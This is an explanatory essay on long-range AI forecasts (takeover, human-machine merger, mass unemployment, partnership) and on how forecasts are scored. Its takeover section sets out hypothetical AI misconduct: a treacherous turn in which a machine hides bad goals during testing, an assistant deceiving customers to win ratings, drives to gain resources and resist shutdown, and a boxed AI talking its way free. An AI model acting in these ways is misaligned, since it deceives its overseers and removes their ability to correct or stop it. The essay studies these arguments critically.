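# Forecasts of machine takeover, mass unemployment, human-machine merger and partnership, and how far they can be tested

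## The four forecasts and how a forecast is scored

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the effort to build machines that can do what people need intelligence to do. Since the 1950s, scientists, executives and futurists have made long-range forecasts about AI, meaning predictions about something ten or more years ahead. Four of them come up repeatedly. In the first, machines take control of the human future. In the second, people merge with machines and stop dying. In the third, machines do all the work. In the fourth, people stay in charge of machines that they build as partners. Most versions assume that somebody first builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine about as capable as people across most intellectual tasks. Some also involve superintelligence, a machine far more capable than any person in nearly every field.

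### Who forecasts what

In a takeover, machines gain lasting control over the human future against people's wishes. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, is the best-known person to warn of one, and he puts the risk of catastrophe at 10% or more. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, calls that figure unscientific, according to Geo.tv's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang slams 'AI godfather' over warning* (2026).

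The main proponent of the merger forecast is Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist. Live Science's *Super-Intelligent Machines*, a popular survey of such predictions, lists him among those who think that people will not have to die after the "singularity", the point at which machine intelligence rivals human intelligence. He also expects most people to use implants that make them smarter and stronger, and machines to be billions of times smarter than people without implants by 2045.

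Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, argued in 1994 that human-level AI would cause mass unemployment if it were easy to copy and cheap to run. Economists call joblessness "technological unemployment" when machines replace labour faster than new work appears. Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, is the natural representative of the fourth forecast, partnership. In his 2022 book *Human-Centered AI*, he argues that designers can automate a great deal and still leave people in control.

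| Forecast | Holder | What will happen | By when | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover | Hinton | AI escapes human control, with catastrophe or extinction as the possible result | No date with the figure | 10% or more |
| Merger | Kurzweil | Implants extend human abilities and death becomes avoidable | After the singularity; 2045 for machines billions of times smarter than unaided people | None |
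| No work | Hanson | Cheap, copyable human-level AI causes mass unemployment | Whenever such AI exists | None |
| Partnership | Shneiderman | Highly automated machines stay under human control | None | None |

As worded here, Hinton's claim has a probability but no date, Kurzweil's has a date but no probability, and the other two have neither. Each man has put his view differently at other times, so the lack of a date or probability here doesn't necessarily mean he has none.

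Some of the four forecasts can be true together. Machines that took over the world could also do its work, so takeover and mass unemployment are compatible. Merger and mass unemployment could both happen if people without implants cannot keep up. Full automation conflicts with partnership as Shneiderman describes it, because people would supervise the machines, and supervising is work. It is compatible with a weaker partnership in which people only own the machines and live on the income. Takeover and partnership cannot both be true at the same time, but one could follow the other. For example, people could stay in charge until 2060 and lose control in 2061. Merger is the hardest to compare with the others because it is unclear what "people are in charge" would mean once a mind runs partly on a machine.

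The probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes cannot add up to more than 100%, so a 10% chance of takeover leaves up to 90% for everything else. Someone could accept the 10% estimate and still think lasting human control is the most likely outcome. Much of the argument between Hinton and his critics is therefore about how seriously to take a 10% chance of something irreversible, and they may disagree far less about what will probably happen.

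### Four types of prediction

The four claims also differ in form, and the form affects how anyone could check them. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, sorted predictions about AI into four types:

- **Timelines and outcomes** put a date on a milestone. Alan Turing's 1950 estimate of how machines would do by 2000 at his test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation, is the classic case.
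- **Scenarios** are conditional: if certain conditions hold, a certain outcome follows. Hanson's claim is their example.
- **Plans** are conditional on a decision. If somebody carries out the plan, it will achieve its goal. One such plan is to build an AI by scanning a human brain and simulating the scan on a computer.
- **Issues and metastatements** are claims about the field or its obstacles, for instance that AIs in general will tend towards certain dangerous behaviours.

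They accept that the types overlap, as the unemployment forecast shows. Besides Hanson's scenario, their examples include a 2011 forecast that AIs would be replacing scientists and other thinking professions within a decade. Scientists were still in work in 2021, so that forecast failed. Its failure doesn't count against Hanson's forecast, which is conditional. He predicted what would follow if someone built cheap human-level AI, so he can be wrong only if that happens and the predicted outcome does not follow. If nobody ever builds it, he was neither right nor wrong, and a forecasting tournament would void the question. Software is already easy to copy, so whether the condition has been met depends mostly on what "human-level" means.

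Human-led design, the practice of building machines so that people set the goals, can intervene and remain responsible, is usually a plan rather than a forecast. It can fail because companies don't adopt it, or because they adopt it and lose control anyway. Only the second failure would show that the plan was wrong, and a defender can nearly always reply that nobody followed it properly. Turning the plan into a forecast also requires estimating the chance of adoption. If the industry has a 50% chance of adopting the design, and the design has an 80% chance of working once adopted (both numbers are invented), the chance of both is 0.5 × 0.8 = 40%. People who argue about "whether human control works" often consider only the 80% chance that it works once adopted.

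The takeover and merger forecasts each combine different kinds of claims. The takeover warning is an outcome claim that depends on a metastatement about the behavior of capable AIs. The merger forecast includes Kurzweil's dates, which are timelines, and the hope of moving a mind into a computer, which depends on something like the brain-scanning plan.

When a claim is vague, Armstrong and Sotala recommend extracting the part that observation could prove wrong. The drawback, as Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) point out in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, is that a claim with more caveats is compatible with more possible futures, so it is more likely to be true but gives the listener less information. People can also be tempted to extract a silly version of an opponent's claim and a safe version of a friend's.

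### What would count as coming true

A resolution criterion is the stated test, with a date and a source, that decides whether a forecast came true. Without a date, a forecast can come true but can't be proved wrong. For example, Hinton told Channel 4 News that AI has not yet had its Chernobyl but will, according to *Кръстникът на съвременния AI*, a Bulgarian report of the interview in 24 Chasa. If a disaster happens, he was right, but if none has happened by 2050, he can say that it is still coming. In the same interview he gave a "significant chance" that superintelligent AI turns on humanity, which one listener could take to mean 5% and another 40%.

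Kurzweil's prediction that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029 has a date, but someone must still decide how long the conversation lasts, who judges it and how many judges the machine has to fool. Armstrong and Sotala therefore seem too generous when they cite it as a prediction that needs no rewording. The event in Hinton's 10% forecast is also unclear. Geo.tv attaches the figure to "catastrophic consequences" in one paragraph and discusses human extinction a few paragraphs later. An AI-assisted pandemic that killed millions would be catastrophic without causing extinction, and it need not involve a takeover.

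Loose criteria do the most damage when they define AGI, because so many other forecasts depend on it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, collects eight families of definition. (Language models drafted most of the review's text, and the RAND team checked it and its citations.) OpenAI's charter refers to systems that do "most economically valuable work" at or above human level, but doesn't specify which tasks count or how many make "most". Another definition requires AI to match the best human professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks, and a third requires it to be able to automate nearly all of AI research. "Transformative AI" is defined by its effects rather than its abilities, and must cause a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution.

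The definition closest to a resolution criterion comes from *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song, Szegedy and colleagues, 2025), which defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". The paper adapts test batteries that psychologists use on people, covering ten areas such as reasoning, memory and perception, and combines the results into a score on which 100% means AGI. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27% and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%, with long-term memory among the worst gaps. An AI must meet the standard in every area, so strength in one cannot make up for failure in another. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) applies this test to the strong claim that AGI has already arrived, and finds that the systems of 2025 do not pass. It also points out that the definition does not specify whether a machine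 may wait for a person to prompt it or has to act on its own.

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) argues against using people as the measure, on the grounds that human cognition is not general in any meaningful way, and proposes measuring how fast a system adapts to new tasks instead. That may be better science, but for scoring a forecast, it matters more that everyone agreed on the test in advance than that the test captures the essence of intelligence.

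Wording alone can move a forecast by decades. Sarma and colleagues report a 2023 survey in which AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for a 50% chance of machines outperforming people at every task, but 2116 for "full automation of labor". Occupations are made up of tasks, so the two dates should be fairly close, and the 69-year gap suggests that many respondents were reacting to the phrasing. Forecasting platforms avoid some of this by writing out concrete criteria. But a concrete target is usually narrower and easier to reach than the idea behind it, which is one reason the Metaculus forecast for AGI, as of early 2026, was as early as about 2033.

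Forecasts also differ in which stage they are about. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, when it is deployed in ordinary products, and when it has measurable effects on society. A researcher who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right. Productivity gains across American manufacturing took two to four decades to appear after factories began to electrify, although software spreads much faster than wiring. The unemployment forecast concerns the last stage, while a takeover might begin at the first, inside a single laboratory.

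Superintelligence has no accepted test. Kurzweil's "billions of times smarter" cannot be checked, because no scale of intelligence can measure a factor of a billion.

### Scoring a probability

The usual measure for a forecast with a criterion and a probability is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950. For a yes-or-no event, it is the squared difference between the probability given and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. (Brier's original version summed over both outcomes, which doubles every figure.) Someone who gives an event a 70% chance scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if it happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and a person who answers 50% to everything gets 0.25 every time.

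Squaring the difference gives forecasters a reason to state what they believe. Suppose a forecaster believes an event has a 70% chance of happening. If she says 70%, her expected score is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If she exaggerates to 100%, it is 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.30, and if she hedges to 50%, it is 0.25. In general, if she believes *p* and states *q*, her expected score is (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*), which is smallest, and therefore best, when *q* equals *p*. A scoring rule is called proper if forecasters get their best expected score by stating their true beliefs. The unsquared difference is not a proper rule because it can reward exaggeration. Under it, the same forecaster has an expected penalty of 0.42 if she says 70% but only 0.30 if she says 100%.

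One score is little evidence of a forecaster's skill, since a 70% forecast should miss three times in ten. With many forecasts, one can check calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match actual frequencies. Events given a 70% chance, for example, should happen about 70% of the time. Forecasts of AGI are weakest here because none has resolved in a way that would let anyone test the experts' calibration on AGI, and a good record on next year's elections may not carry over.

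A forecaster can also be perfectly calibrated without any insight. Suppose it rains in a city on 30 days in every 100. The base rate, which is how often events of the same kind have happened before, is then 30%. A forecaster who says 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.21 on average. Suppose a second forecaster says 90% on 20 of the days, and it rains on 18 of them. She says 15% on the other 80, and it rains on 12 of them. She is also perfectly calibrated, but she scores 0.12. The difference of 0.09 is how much her skill improves on forecasting the base rate.

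It is hard to choose which past events to compare with long-range forecasts about AI. Past waves of automation could supply a base rate for mass unemployment, if human-level AI belongs in the same class as the power loom. For takeover, no machine has taken over a civilisation before, and it is hard to say what else should count as similar. Hinton concedes something close to this when he argues that nobody can accurately calculate the risk from a technology that has never existed. His 10% is a judgement, and Huang is right that no experiment produced it. Weather forecasters and bookmakers also use judgement, but their numbers can still be scored once they have a date and a criterion.

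A correct forecast may deserve little credit if it was easy. A forecast of no rain tomorrow in the Sahara will almost always be right, but it shows almost no skill. A fair test compares a forecast with the base rate, or with what other informed people predicted at the time. If most specialists give an event a 10% chance, one gives it 70%, and it happens, they score 0.81 and she scores 0.09, where lower is better.

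Huang's own forecasting is the easy case. *Enough predictions* (Scribner, 2026) reports that in September 2026 he called predictions of AI doom hurtful and said there had been enough of them. He has also predicted that there is virtually no chance of AI causing human extinction by 2030. Suppose "virtually no chance" means 0.1%, and a much more worried forecaster gives 10% for the same period. If humanity is still here at the end of 2030, Huang scores 0.000001 and the worried forecaster scores 0.01, both close to the perfect score of 0. An observer who began by thinking the two equally likely to have the right probability should then favour Huang by only about 53% to 47%.

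## The forecast that machines take control

Hinton's warning goes back at least to Turing's *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), a talk for *The '51 Society*, a BBC radio discussion programme. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early arguments about AI, quotes the main lines. Turing said that once machine thinking had started, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers", because machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. He concluded that "At some stage therefore we should have to expect the machines to take control". He gave no date, and in these lines he didn't explain why machines cleverer than people would end up in charge of them. He referred his listeners to *Erewhon*, Samuel Butler's 1872 novel about a country that destroyed its machines for fear of what they might become.

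### Good's intelligence explosion

I. J. Good, a statistician who had broken codes with Turing during the Second World War, proposed a mechanism. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that beat people at every intellectual activity would design better machines than people could, and those machines would be better designers still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He had described the idea by 1959, but the version people quote comes from *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966), which many writers date to 1965.

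In the paper's most famous sentence, Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that people need ever make, provided that the machine is "docile enough to tell us how to ...". Quotations often leave out this condition, as organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's* does. Good did not know how to control such a machine and was relying on the machine to explain how.

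Good still wanted someone to build the machine. His paper begins, "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine". He wrote that during the Cold War, when he had some reason to think people needed help. He later changed his mind. In *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, the filmmaker James Barrat quotes a biographical note that Good wrote for an award in 1998 but never read aloud. Writing about himself in the third person, Good said "He thinks we are lemmings". He now suspected that "survival" should be "extinction", because international competition would keep people from stopping the machines.

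Good also thought it "more probable than not" that somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. Nobody did, so his forecast, which implies a probability above 50%, has a Brier score above 0.25.

The explosion depends on a quantity that nobody has measured. If each unit of improvement in a machine's ability lets it find another *r* units, the total improvement from the first unit is 1 + *r* + *r*² + …, which comes to 1/(1 − *r*) when *r* is below 1. With *r* = 0.5 the machine gains two units, and with *r* = 0.9 it gains ten. If *r* is 1 or more, the sum has no limit, though even a finite sum could leave people far behind. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has warned about superintelligence for more than twenty years, analyses the explosion in similar terms, as the return a machine gets from reinvesting its intelligence in itself, and calls it an open problem.

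### Moravec and de Garis

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, expected machines to replace people and looked forward to it. In *Mind Children* (1988), he predicted that they would equal people within forty years, by 2028. In organism.earth's *All quotes from Hans Moravec’s*, he describes a human race "usurped by its own artificial progeny", and adds that this is "not oblivion". He thought of the machines as humanity's children. In *The Universal Robot*, he predicts that they will learn people's skills, share their goals and spread into space, while Earth becomes a nature preserve for the humans who stay behind.

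Whether that counts as a takeover depends on consent. It is a takeover if it happens even though most people object, however worthy the successors are, but not if people willingly hand over control to successors who share their values. Moravec's description of the change as "a very natural one" doesn't address who decides.

Moravec also gave a timetable:

- **2000–2010:** general-purpose robots with about the brainpower of a reptile clean bathrooms and cook gourmet meals.
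- **2010–2020:** robots learn from reward and punishment.
- **2020–2030:** robots rehearse their actions in a simulation before they move.
- **2030–2040:** robots reason, and have most human abilities.
- **From 2050:** robots could replace people in every essential task.

Moravec missed the first date, since nobody in 2010 sold a robot that could do that range of work. He also estimated that imitating a whole brain would take ten trillion calculations per second, and he expected computers to be that fast in less than fifty years. Consumer graphics cards reached that speed early, in about 2016. They did not make computers as intelligent as people, so either his estimate was too low or fast hardware is not enough.

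Hugo de Garis was torn about building artificial brains at Xiamen University in China, because he predicted that the dispute over such work would kill billions of people. He set out the prediction in a 2005 book and a short paper, both titled *The Artilect War*. "Artilects" are his name for machines trillions of trillions of times as capable as people. "Cosmists" want to build them, "Terrans" want to prevent it in case artilects exterminate humanity, and "Cyborgs" want to become artilects themselves. He predicts that the Terrans will attack late this century, while they can still win. This is mainly a forecast of how people will respond to the prospect of a takeover, and it could come true without a machine ever taking control.

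The evidence for it is thin. De Garis gets the death toll by extrapolating from three conflicts, the Napoleonic Wars (1 million dead), the First World War (20 million) and the Second (50 to 100 million), but almost any kind of curve can be fitted to three points. His evidence that opinion will divide about evenly comes from votes he takes at his own talks. His case for godlike machines rests on how many bits they could process, although he concedes that the supercomputers of his day nearly matched the brain on that measure and were far from intelligent. Transhumanism Wiki's *Hugo de Garis* quotes another AI researcher, Chris Malcolm, who called the scenario "entertaining science fiction horror stories".

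He did give a date for one of his steps, predicting that by about 2020 engineers would store one bit on a single atom, so that a handheld object could hold a trillion trillion bits. Researchers at IBM stored a bit on a single atom in a laboratory in 2017, but the largest drives on sale in 2020 held roughly a billionth of what he described. Because he was right about single-atom storage but wrong about the handheld object, friendly and hostile judges could score the forecast differently by choosing different parts of it.

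### Scoring Vinge's date

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, gave the forecast its best-known date. He presented *The Coming Technological Singularity* in March 1993 at a symposium that NASA co-sponsored. He wrote in the abstract that "within thirty years, we will have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence" and that "the human era will be ended" shortly after.

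The abstract of Vinge's essay sets a deadline that passed in March 2023, but the essay itself gives a later one. Citing a friend's complaint that AI enthusiasts had been promising results in thirty years for the past thirty years, Vinge names a range: "I'll be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030." He added notes to the essay in 2003, and in the reprint that includes them, *Technological Singularity* (2013), he still calls the range reasonable.

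The event is the creation of greater-than-human intelligence, and Vinge allowed four ways of getting there: a computer, a network, a person closely linked to a computer, or better human biology. Including people linked to computers makes the forecast harder to judge. Vinge thought that someone with a PhD and a good workstation could already get top marks on any written intelligence test in 1993. A judge who counted that as superhuman would have to say that the event came earlier than Vinge forecast. On the ordinary reading, a machine that outdoes people generally, it had not happened by 2005. It has not clearly happened by December 2026 either, though machines now beat most people at many particular tasks. On this reading, Vinge was right about the early limit and wrong about the thirty years, and the late limit, the end of 2030, has not yet passed.

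Scoring Vinge's forecast requires turning "surprised" into a probability. If it means a 5% chance on each side of the range, 90% is left for 2005 to 2030, and he will score 0.01 if the event happens by the end of 2030 and 0.81 if it doesn't. If the 90% is spread evenly over the 26 years, 13.8% falls in 2027 to 2030, compared with 5% for later or never. Someone who accepted the range in 1993, and has learned nothing since except that the event hasn't happened yet, should then give superhuman intelligence a probability of 13.8/(13.8 + 5), or about 73%, by the end of 2030. This is a bold forecast, since the Metaculus date for AGI, which is a lower bar, implies less than 50% for the same period.

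Even if the machine arrives on time, the forecast that the human era will end must be scored separately. Vinge speculates about what happens "a month or two (or a day or two)" afterwards, but he doesn't commit to either interval. He lists human extinction among the possible results and writes that he would be more comfortable watching from a thousand years away.

In 1993 Vinge also wrote that if he was wrong, he would expect improvements in hardware to level off in the early 2000s. Ten years later he thought a more likely sign was that people would have powerful enough hardware but be unable to write the software. Engineers have since found a way around much of that problem by training AI systems on examples and rewards instead of writing out their abilities line by line. The systems acquire abilities that nobody specified. But nobody writes out their goals line by line either, and the modern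 argument for takeover depends heavily on that.

### The modern argument

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, gave the argument its standard form in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He feared a takeover but thought people could avoid one if they solved the problem of control first. Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares are much less hopeful in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They predict that everyone will die if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like present methods. Like Hanson's forecast, this is a scenario, and it fails only if somebody builds such a machine and people survive.

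Versions of the argument differ, but most need these five premises:

| | Premise | What it assumes | What people can test beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Machines come to exceed people at the skills that bring power, such as research, planning and persuasion | Progress does not stop near the human level | Most of it, one skill at a time |
| 2 | The machines pursue goals | Developers want systems that act on their own for long periods, or training produces them anyway | Whether a system keeps to an aim when circumstances change |
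| 3 | Training does not reliably give them the goals that their makers intended | A system can behave well in training for the wrong reason | Failures in weaker systems; a lack of failures says less |
| 4 | Gaining resources and avoiding shutdown help with most goals | The machine sees the connection, and nothing else it wants rules it out | Whether weaker systems do this in trials |
| 5 | People cannot reverse the result | Machines act too fast, too secretly or too widely for people to respond | Single safeguards, but not all of them against a superior opponent |

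An invented case shows how premise 3 could be true. A company trains an assistant by rewarding it for answers that customers rate highly. The result could be an assistant that aims to help or one that aims for high ratings. The company sees only the assistant's behaviour, which is the same in both cases as long as customers can tell good answers from bad ones. The behaviour differs once the assistant can please a customer with a convincing falsehood.

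Bostrom adds a harder problem, which he calls the treacherous turn. A machine with the wrong goals that understood its situation would behave well while it was weak, since its makers would otherwise correct it or switch it off. A pass on a safety test is therefore weaker evidence than a failure. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 99% of machines with good goals pass a test, and that 90% of machines with bad goals also pass because they can tell what the testers want. Someone who initially thinks a machine is 50% likely to have bad goals should raise that to 91% after a failure, but lower it only to 48% after a pass. A test that bad machines often failed would be much more informative. Developers have already seen some misbehaviour in present systems, though people disagree about how well it predicts the behaviour of later ones.

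The classic source for premise 4 is Stephen Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), which argues that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have certain tendencies "unless explicitly counteracted". Omohundro's example is a chess machine whose only aim is to play well. More computing power would help it play better, and it can't play if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to acquire computers and resist shutdown, although nobody programmed it to do either. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018), a sceptical university blog post, takes this to mean that people should fear even simple chess algorithms. But Omohundro's abstract limits the claim to advanced systems, and a program that can consider only chess moves can't plan to acquire computers.

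Armstrong and colleagues offer a better criticism by separating the claim that an advanced AI *could* develop these drives, which they think is almost certainly true, from the claim that it very probably *would*. Human behavior counts against the stronger claim, since many people turn down powerful careers and some avoid improving their own reasoning. If a machine can have any motive that a person can have, anyone making the stronger claim has to explain why nearly all machines would want power when so many people don't.

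They also question the mathematics behind it. Omohundro relies on a theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern about expected utility, which is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability and added up. An agent whose choices don't maximise some expected utility is open to exploitation. For example, someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay a little for each swap and end up with the original item and less money. Omohundro infers that advanced machines will turn themselves into maximisers. Armstrong and colleagues give several reasons why they might not:

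- People are exploitable in theory but rarely lose much in practice. They buy the occasional extended warranty and carry on.
- A machine that rebuilt itself as a maximiser might permanently lose values that it had failed to write into its utility function.
- A group of machines might agree to stay imperfectly rational for the sake of getting along.

The pressure to become a maximiser is greatest where competitors will exploit every weakness. Even then, calling a machine a maximiser predicts very little, because any series of decisions maximises *some* utility function. The dangerous case is a machine that will sacrifice everything else for a simple goal. Armstrong and colleagues consider this case plausible but unproven, and they value Omohundro's work more as a warning of what could happen than as a statement of what must happen.

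Premise 5 is the hardest to test. The classic argument for it is Vinge's reply to the engineer Eric Drexler, who thought that people could confine a superhuman machine and use its results safely. Vinge asks the reader to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. One week for the masters would be about 19,000 years for the prisoner, who would surely think of helpful-sounding advice to give them that led to freedom. He thought that building rules into the machine would fail too, because rules strict enough to be safe would make it less capable, and competitors would then build unsafe machines. Engineers can test a particular lock or off switch on the systems they have, but testing it against a machine much cleverer than they are would require building one.

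### Objections

Yann LeCun, a computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and the psychologist Steven Pinker deny that intelligent machines would want to dominate anyone. Pinker argued in *Enlightenment Now* (2018) that intelligence is the ability to find means to an end, and that the end has to come from somewhere else. LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in *Scientific American* in 2019 that people evolved a drive to dominate, and that machines have no such evolutionary history.

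Bostrom accepts part of this argument. He holds that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal, which he calls the orthogonality thesis. It follows that a clever machine need not want power, as Pinker concludes, and that it need not want what people want, as Bostrom concludes. They disagree about premise 4, because a machine that doesn't want power for its own sake could still seek it as a means to something else. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, gives the example of a robot sent to fetch coffee. It can't fetch the coffee if it is switched off, so it has a reason to stay on.

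LeCun replies that engineers can build in objectives that rule out harmful means. If they can do so reliably, premise 3 is false and the argument fails. Pinker replies that a machine clever enough to run the world would not be stupid enough to badly misread its instructions. That answers the worry about misunderstanding, but a machine could understand its makers perfectly and still pursue whatever goal it acquired in training, just as people use contraception even though they know that sex evolved for reproduction.

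Another objection is that thinking is only part of getting things done. A drug invented by a machine still has to go through trials, and a better chip still needs a factory that takes years to build. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that institutions slow things down further, especially where mistakes are dangerous. Intelligence may also have diminishing returns. Vinge half-jokingly proposed a law by which the best possible software improves only with the logarithm of the hardware's power. Under such a law, hardware would have to go from a million times its original power to a trillion times its original power to make the software twice as effective.

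These limits would slow an intelligence explosion, and severe ones would prevent it. They do less against takeover itself. A machine doesn't have to outrun physics if it can outrun people, who face the same waits for trials and factories. And a takeover that lasted forty years would still be a takeover. Vinge distinguished a "hard takeoff", in which control passes to superhuman machines within a few hundred hours, from a "soft takeoff" that takes decades or even more than a century. Physical and institutional limits are a good reason to doubt the hard version. (AI 2027, a scenario published in 2025, falls between the two.)

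The third objection is that a slower change would also give people time to notice and respond. Vinge thought this would make no difference, because a country that banned the technology would only ensure that someone else got it first. He was too sure of this, since many countries have banned human cloning and no rival has raced ahead with it. But cloning offers a government very little, whereas AI offers it money and weapons, which weakens the precedent. If Bostrom is right about the treacherous turn, people may also have little to notice until the machines are strong.

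People might also notice and do nothing. Moravec expected robots to become indispensable while they were developing purposes of their own. Each decision to rely on them could be sensible for the person who made it. By the time anyone wanted to switch the machines off, this might be like switching off the electricity supply, which governments have the power to do but which would almost always cause too much harm.

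## The forecast that people merge with machines and stop dying

Ray Kurzweil agrees with Good and Vinge that machines will far outgrow the unaided human mind, but he thinks people will keep up by merging with them. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) and *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), he predicts that people will connect their brains to computers and later copy their minds onto them, while medicine stops them from dying of old age. These predictions are separable, since medicine might prevent deaths from old age without anyone having a brain implant, and implants might become common among people who still die at 85.

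### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil gets his dates from the theory of progress in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001). He argued that progress speeds up because people use the best tools of one period to build those of the next, and he estimated that its rate doubles every decade. At that pace, a century would bring about 15,000 years of progress, measured at the rate of the century's first year. His figure is 20,000, presumably because he expects the doublings to speed up too.

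His best evidence is the price of computing. He plotted 49 calculators and computers from the twentieth century and found that the speed $1,000 could buy doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and about every year by 2001. Each technology followed an S-curve, improving slowly, then quickly, then levelling off. But engineers moved to a new technology when the old one neared its limit, and the overall trend continued through five technologies.

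He explains this with a simple model in which computing power is proportional to people's knowledge of how to build computers, and people gain knowledge at a rate proportional to their computing power. If *W* is knowledge, then d*W*/d*t* = *kW*, and *W* grows exponentially, as e^(*kt*). If people also spend more on computing every year, *W* grows faster still. The weak point is the assumption that *k* doesn't fall. It will fall if people make the easy discoveries first. The economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues found in 2020 that keeping up the usual growth in chip density took 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

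According to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), Kurzweil claims that the exponential trend makes the Singularity inevitable, not just likely. A trend can't show that something is inevitable, and this one fits computing much better than it fits everything else. In medicine, Jack Scannell and his colleagues found in 2012 that the number of new drugs per billion dollars of research had fallen exponentially since 1950, halving about every nine years.

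Kurzweil has a good answer to people who say that he underestimates the brain. He calculates that if matching it takes a thousand times more computing power than he assumed, the delay is only about nine years, and if it takes a million times more, the delay is 17 years. This argument works wherever computing power is the obstacle, but it doesn't help with a clinical trial that takes ten years however fast the computers are.

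### The path to 2045

Kurzweil's present timetable has four main steps:

- **2029:** computers pass the Turing test, a date he repeated in Lex Fridman Podcast's *Ray Kurzweil*.
- **Around 2030:** medicine begins to add more than a year to the remaining life expectancy of the most careful people for every year that passes.
- **The 2030s:** robots the size of blood cells repair the body and connect the brain to computers elsewhere.
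- **2045:** the Singularity, by which he means that people's thinking has become mostly digital.

The predicted date of 2045 has stayed the same, but the description of what will happen by then has changed. In WNYC Studios' *The Future Brain*, Kurzweil said that the intelligence of human-machine civilisation would have multiplied a billionfold by 2045. The figure in the headline of PC Gamer's *Google's AI visionary says we'll expand intelligence a millionfold by 2045* is a thousand times smaller, though the two figures may refer to different things.

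In 2001 Kurzweil thought the most promising way to reach human-level software was to scan a brain and copy its design. Engineers instead built present systems mostly by training them on text, so the 2029 forecast no longer depends on brain scans.

The third step needs robots that nobody has built. Kurzweil wrote in 2001 that people could "conservatively expect" them by around 2030. In late 2025, engineers at the universities of Pennsylvania and Michigan presented swimming robots with their own sensors and computers, each about 200 by 300 by 50 micrometres. Kurzweil estimated that technology shrinks by a factor of 5.6 in each dimension per decade. At that rate, the 200-micrometre side would shrink to the width of a red blood cell, about 8 micrometres, in about 2044. The robots would still have to navigate a living brain without harming it.

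### Warwick and brain implants

Kevin Warwick, a British engineer who did his best-known work at the University of Reading, thinks people have to upgrade themselves or machines will outclass them. He has compared people who refuse upgrades to the chimpanzees of the future.

He first experimented on himself in 1998, when he had a radio chip in his arm for nine days, and doors and lights in his building responded to it. In 2002 surgeons connected 100 electrodes to a nerve in his left arm for about three months. He used the signals to move a robot hand on the other side of the Atlantic, learned to sense distance through an ultrasound device, and exchanged simple pulses with his wife, who also had electrodes in her arm. The experiments showed that signals can pass in both directions between a healthy nerve and a machine. They did not make him any cleverer, and nothing was connected directly to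 his brain.

Later trials did put electrodes in the brain, mainly to restore abilities that people had lost:

- **Speech:** In 2023 a Stanford team turned a paralysed woman's attempts to speak into text at 62 words per minute, with about a quarter of the words wrong. In 2024 a team at the University of California, Davis, got 97.5% of the words right for a man with the same disease, at about 32 words per minute. Ordinary conversation runs at about 150.
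- **Cursor control:** Elon Musk's company Neuralink said in January 2026 that 21 people had enrolled in its trials. Its first patient, who is paralysed below the shoulders, reached 8 bits per second on a cursor test in 2024. The company's engineers managed about 10 with an ordinary mouse.
- **Simple selections:** The company Synchron has put 16 electrodes into a vein beside the brain in ten people, without opening the skull. They can choose items on a screen.

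English carries roughly one bit per letter, so 32 words per minute is about 3 bits per second, compared with about 15 for conversation. That rate is a great improvement for someone who can't speak, but a healthy person would gain nothing from it, because speaking is faster and doesn't require surgery.

Warwick's argument requires implants that outperform the mouth, hands and eyes, but a faster connection to the brain may not be enough. Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister, neuroscientists at Caltech, estimated in 2024 that people act and decide at only about 10 bits per second, although their senses take in around a billion bits per second. If the limit is inside the brain, a faster connection won't remove it. Kurzweil's plan could in principle avoid this problem, because he wants to add thinking capacity outside the skull. But that requires writing complex information into the brain, and the implants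 in the trials above only read signals from it.

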